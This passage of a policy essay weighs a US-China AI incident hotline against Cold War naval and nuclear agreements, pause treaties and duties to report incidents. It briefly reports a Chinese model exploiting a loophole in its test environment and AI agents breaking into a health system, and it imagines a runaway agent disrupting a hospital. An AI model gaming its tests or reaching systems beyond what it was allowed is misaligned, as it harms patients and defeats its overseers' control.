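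Rawls's objection is much stronger against a pact like this than against a warning channel, because the pact would freeze what the two countries are competing over. Gan (2026) models the same kind of instability in *Agreements Have a Clock*, though he doesn't discuss Rawls. He tests Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the two countries pause development under inspection from 2035 to 2040.

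In his example, a follower that secretly broke the pause at the start would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. The leader could use that time to detect the cheating and respond. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so by month 24 the same secret advance would take only 5.74 months. As this time shrinks, deterring cheating requires more monitoring. The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the time falls below 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to month 31.8, still only about half of Plan A's sixty months.

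Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and they depend on assumptions about what each government wants. He also leaves out the risk that inspections would expose military secrets, which would probably make agreement harder. In his model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Near-equality therefore makes a pause harder to keep, whereas the Chinese scholar Hu Bo thought that a balance between the superpowers had made crisis management easier during the Cold War.

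A warning channel is not a substitute for limits on AI, but the need for limits is a poor reason to reject the channel, since two governments that haven't yet agreed on what counts as an accident are unlikely to let each other's inspectors count their chips.

### Traps and delays

Each government suspects that talks about AI are meant to constrain it. Sullivan said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits "as being a trap", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Four people who attended the 2024 meeting in Geneva told the newspaper that the Chinese delegates had treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry.

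The R Street Institute has the same fear about China. It recalls that Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty system in 1934, after the other signatories had planned their fleets around its limits, and that the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built a huge weapons programme. It argues that AI would be worse, because outsiders can't tell a research programme that obeys a treaty from one that breaks it. Scher and his co-authors would answer that inspectors can count chips, which is a fairly good answer for large training runs but a much weaker one for research.

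Both historical examples concern limits on weapons, which leave the honest side with fewer weapons. A country that receives no warning over an incident channel is no worse off than it would be without one, unless it had relaxed its own defences. The trap is therefore a poor reason to refuse warnings, though it does justify watching for drift from warnings to limits, as R Street recommends.

The worry about stalling applies more directly to the channel. In September, both governments rejected calls to slow development. A dialogue lets them say they are dealing with the danger while companies carry on as before, possibly for years. How quickly they take easy steps, such as naming the staff and sending a test message, is the best sign of whether they are stalling. The 1963 hotline went into service ten weeks after the signing. More than seven weeks after the September announcement, neither government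 had said publicly who would staff the AI channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). That is slow, but the 1963 delegations had settled the details before they signed, so it is too early to call it stalling.

### Borrowing from the naval agreement

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre made the best-known attempt to adapt INCSEA to AI in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They were thinking of drones and robot ships. A human captain can follow an order such as "defend our claims, but don't start a war" because he understands its purpose. An autonomous ship follows its programming even in situations its programmers never imagined, and the other side can't tell whether a human chose what it did.

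They proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" with rules for how autonomous machines behave near foreign forces. Governments would also share information about deployments in disputed areas and consult when something went wrong, perhaps over a hotline. Their other measures included marking machines to show how autonomous they are and keeping them out of certain areas.

Their best argument is that other countries can verify how a drone behaves. Outsiders can't see its code, but anyone nearby can see whether it keeps its distance. They also wanted rules that a side would hurt itself by breaking, like the ban on refusing to take prisoners, since an army that refuses gives its enemy a reason to fight to the death. A government could start alone by announcing that its robot ships will fire only if fired on. If every navy followed this rule, no machine would shoot first. The rule's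 weakness is that if a sensor mistook a flare for a shot, the machines could start fighting while both sides followed it.

Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged that earlier agreements had not ended dangerous encounters between American and Chinese forces, but they found some Chinese interest in measures like INCSEA. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, had cited it in 2020 when he called for similar measures, including on military AI. CNAS returned to the idea in *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), which dealt with uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific. Such rules would have covered the American drone that came down in the Black Sea in 2023, which INCSEA's definition of an aircraft excluded.

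Later proposals covered software rather than machines at sea. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) suggested a hotline and an accidents agreement modelled on the one from 1971. Each government would report accidents and give advance notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled weapons, much as the nuclear powers do for missile tests. The September 2026 channel includes no similar advance notices.

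That same month, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals from a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Jiang wanted a military hotline for AI incidents and protection for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries couldn't use the same words to justify different things. Washington and Moscow had used "peaceful coexistence" in that way.

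In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA). The two countries would agree on definitions, share information, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards, with industry and technical officials taking part. Godek and Elmgren argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. China benefited little from the MMCA and often suspended it, which fits their argument, though the meetings resumed each time.

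*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, calls for Washington and Beijing to develop "a habit of talking". The awkward first exchange over the hotline in 1967 supports this, and Ruhl had also wanted a shared culture of using such links. But habit has limits, since American and Chinese officers had been meeting for more than twenty years when Beijing cancelled their talks in 2022.

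### From ships to software

AI agents only partly meet the conditions under which INCSEA worked. Both crews can see a collision at sea, but when an AI agent enters a hospital's network, the engineers there see only unusual traffic, perhaps from rented servers in a third country. Horowitz and Scharre's argument about visible behaviour applies to a drone but not to a program moving through a network.

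Even a good investigation may not establish who was responsible for an attack by an AI agent. A collision at sea leaves little doubt about which navy's destroyer was involved, but investigators could trace an agent to an American company and still not know whether somebody in Washington had ordered the attack. An article in Lawfare notes that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing, and easier still when there are no agreed rules. Governments also tend to assume the worst. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models, probably with "Chinese government awareness", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

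Shared danger is the most promising condition, though Chinese industry has doubts about it. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese systems were advanced enough to meet the "type of risk" that worried the Americans. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) gives reasons to think they soon will be. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its test environment, and an official Chinese safety framework warned in September that AI's growth might outrun human control. A country can also suffer from dangerous agents it didn't build. Networks in both countries are exposed, so the danger is more mutual than it was off the Chinese coast.

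Governments have much less control over AI companies than they had over their navies. An admiral who accepted a complaint could order his captains to stop, but Bessent can't give an AI company such an order. The same Straits Times article reports doubts about the alert system because private firms have so little part in it. Open-weight models make this problem harder for China. About 70 per cent of the modified models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones, according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. If somebody in Brazil runs one and it attacks an American bank, Beijing may know no more than Washington does.

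Naval officers also had obvious counterparts, and they still do. At the Shanghai talks in November, American and Chinese officers reviewed how their forces had followed the rules for encounters that year, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The two countries have no matching services for AI. China set up its version of an AI safety institute in February 2025, but *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the institute mainly represented China abroad and did not seem designed to test models. In the US, R Street objects that the Treasury should not be setting technical norms for AI safety. Finance officials can agree to pass on a warning, but they can't judge whether a company's explanation makes sense.

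A hotline doesn't help when an incident moves too fast for governments to use it, or when nobody knows the incident has happened. Sisson and Jiang warn that an attack on a nuclear command network might leave a government only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered it, which is too little time for a hotline that needs a translator and a political decision. Other incidents go unnoticed for months. OpenAI's agents entered the Australian health system in June 2026, but the company discovered this only in August and told the government in September, according to Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*.

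The two navies protected their secrets by leaving submerged submarines out of the 1972 agreement. AI negotiators will find secrets harder to leave out, because a useful warning has to explain what the agent did. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium expects that China would withhold information after a major incident, as it did with COVID-19. American companies guard their information too. According to *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), outside investigators wrote the fullest account of one OpenAI incident on the company's premises, and OpenAI could redact what they published. The company acknowledged that no agreed standard governs such disclosures.

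### An agent in a Chinese hospital

The runaway American agent in the Chengdu hospital might shut down the system that schedules operations. In this scenario, the hospital calls the police within the hour, and by evening Chinese investigators have traced the traffic to servers in Virginia.

A hotline would let Beijing ask about an incident involving American AI agents the same night. Zilan Qian of GovAI, a think tank on AI policy, told Channel 4 News that each side needs a way to convince the other that its agents acted on their own. The honest American answer would probably be that nobody in Washington knew yet. That would be better than silence, but Beijing couldn't check it. Russian officers in Syria gave a false answer over a similar line in 2018.

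The Americans would be more convincing if they found the company and told Beijing exactly when the company would cut the agent off. If the traffic stopped at that minute, Chinese officials would know that Washington had reached whoever was running the agent. They still wouldn't know that the attack was an accident, since a government that had ordered it could also end it on schedule.

Suppose instead that the agent only copies patient records and breaks nothing, so the hospital doesn't notice. Nobody uses the hotline, and the notification duty matters most. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that companies report an incident to their own government within 24 hours of discovering it, describing what happened, the effects and their response. American officials would then have to pass this on to Beijing. In the Australian case, such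 a rule could have cut the delay between discovery and notice from weeks to days. It would not have shortened the roughly two months before the company discovered the breach.

A duty to report would also make silence a breach of the agreement. With only a voluntary channel, Washington could stay silent about the hospital without breaking a promise. If it had a duty to report and Beijing later found the agent, China could complain of a definite breach, and American officials would know this when deciding whether to call. An AI agreement would lose much of this benefit if, like the 1971 nuclear agreement, it let each government judge for itself what was serious enough to report.

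Months later, an annual review would cover the questions that nobody had time for that night, such as why a test agent could reach the internet at all and whether the company had seen it try before. Chinese engineers could compare the hospital's logs with the company's, as naval officers did with charts and film, to see whether the same fault explained other break-ins. This would require the company's engineers to attend and its records to survive. In the incident that *The Crowd in the Machine* describes, the richest data remains sealed, and OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the main model. The company might also replace its model twice within a year, so a meeting every three months would suit the technology better.

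With all three, the two governments would have a good chance of keeping the hospital incident from becoming a confrontation, but none of the three would have helped the patients who missed operations that first night. Only the review would make another incident less likely, and only if the company changed how it tests its agents.

### The price of walking out: the author's own calculation

Quiet agreements often survive because suspending them does more harm than it seems to. A small calculation of the author's own, using invented numbers, shows why.

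Say that a pact is worth 1 to a government each year, and that its future after this year is worth 9. (This is what one gets by counting each year's benefit as 90 per cent of the year before, since 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on adds up to 9.) The government is angry about something else and considers suspending the pact for a year. It loses this year's benefit for certain. It also runs a 20 per cent risk that the other side never comes back, which would cost it the whole future. The expected cost is

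1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8

Suspension is therefore worthwhile only if the political signal is worth more than 2.8. Suspending a pact that few people have heard of sends a weak signal, because nobody outside the two delegations would notice. Suppose that signal is worth 1, and publicity adds another 1 because voters and allies can now see the government being tough. The total of 2 is still too low. If officials also believe in linkage, and see a 20 per cent chance that suspension will win a concession worth 5 on another issue, that adds 1 more. The signal is then worth 3, and the government suspends the pact.

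The cost also depends on what the pact is worth to the side that might leave.

| Situation of the government thinking of leaving | Cost of a year's suspension |
|---|---|
| It gains 1 a year and might lose the pact for good | 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8 |
| It gains 1 a year and is sure the other side will come back | 1 |
| It gains only 0.2 a year and might lose the pact for good | 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.56 |
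| It gains only 0.2 a year and is sure the other side will come back | 0.2 |

The last row looks much like Beijing's position in August 2022. Beijing gained little from the maritime talks and had good reason to expect the Americans would return whenever it let them. The meetings stopped for about twenty months and resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News. American eagerness to keep talking was sensible in itself, but it meant Beijing lost less each time it suspended the talks.

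This calculation leaves a lot out. No government adds up its interests this way, and the risk of permanently losing a pact is probably higher in a bigger quarrel. If that risk were 40 per cent, the loss in the first row would be 4.6.

The AI incident channel has both disadvantages. Two presidents announced it, so suspending it would make headlines, and it belongs to the trade consultations, where linkage is routine. Greater danger would make suspension less attractive. If runaway agents harmed more hospitals and banks, and the channel became worth 3 a year to each government, a year's suspension would mean a loss of 8.4. Holding regular meetings for the technical staff, separate from the tariff talks, would also help.
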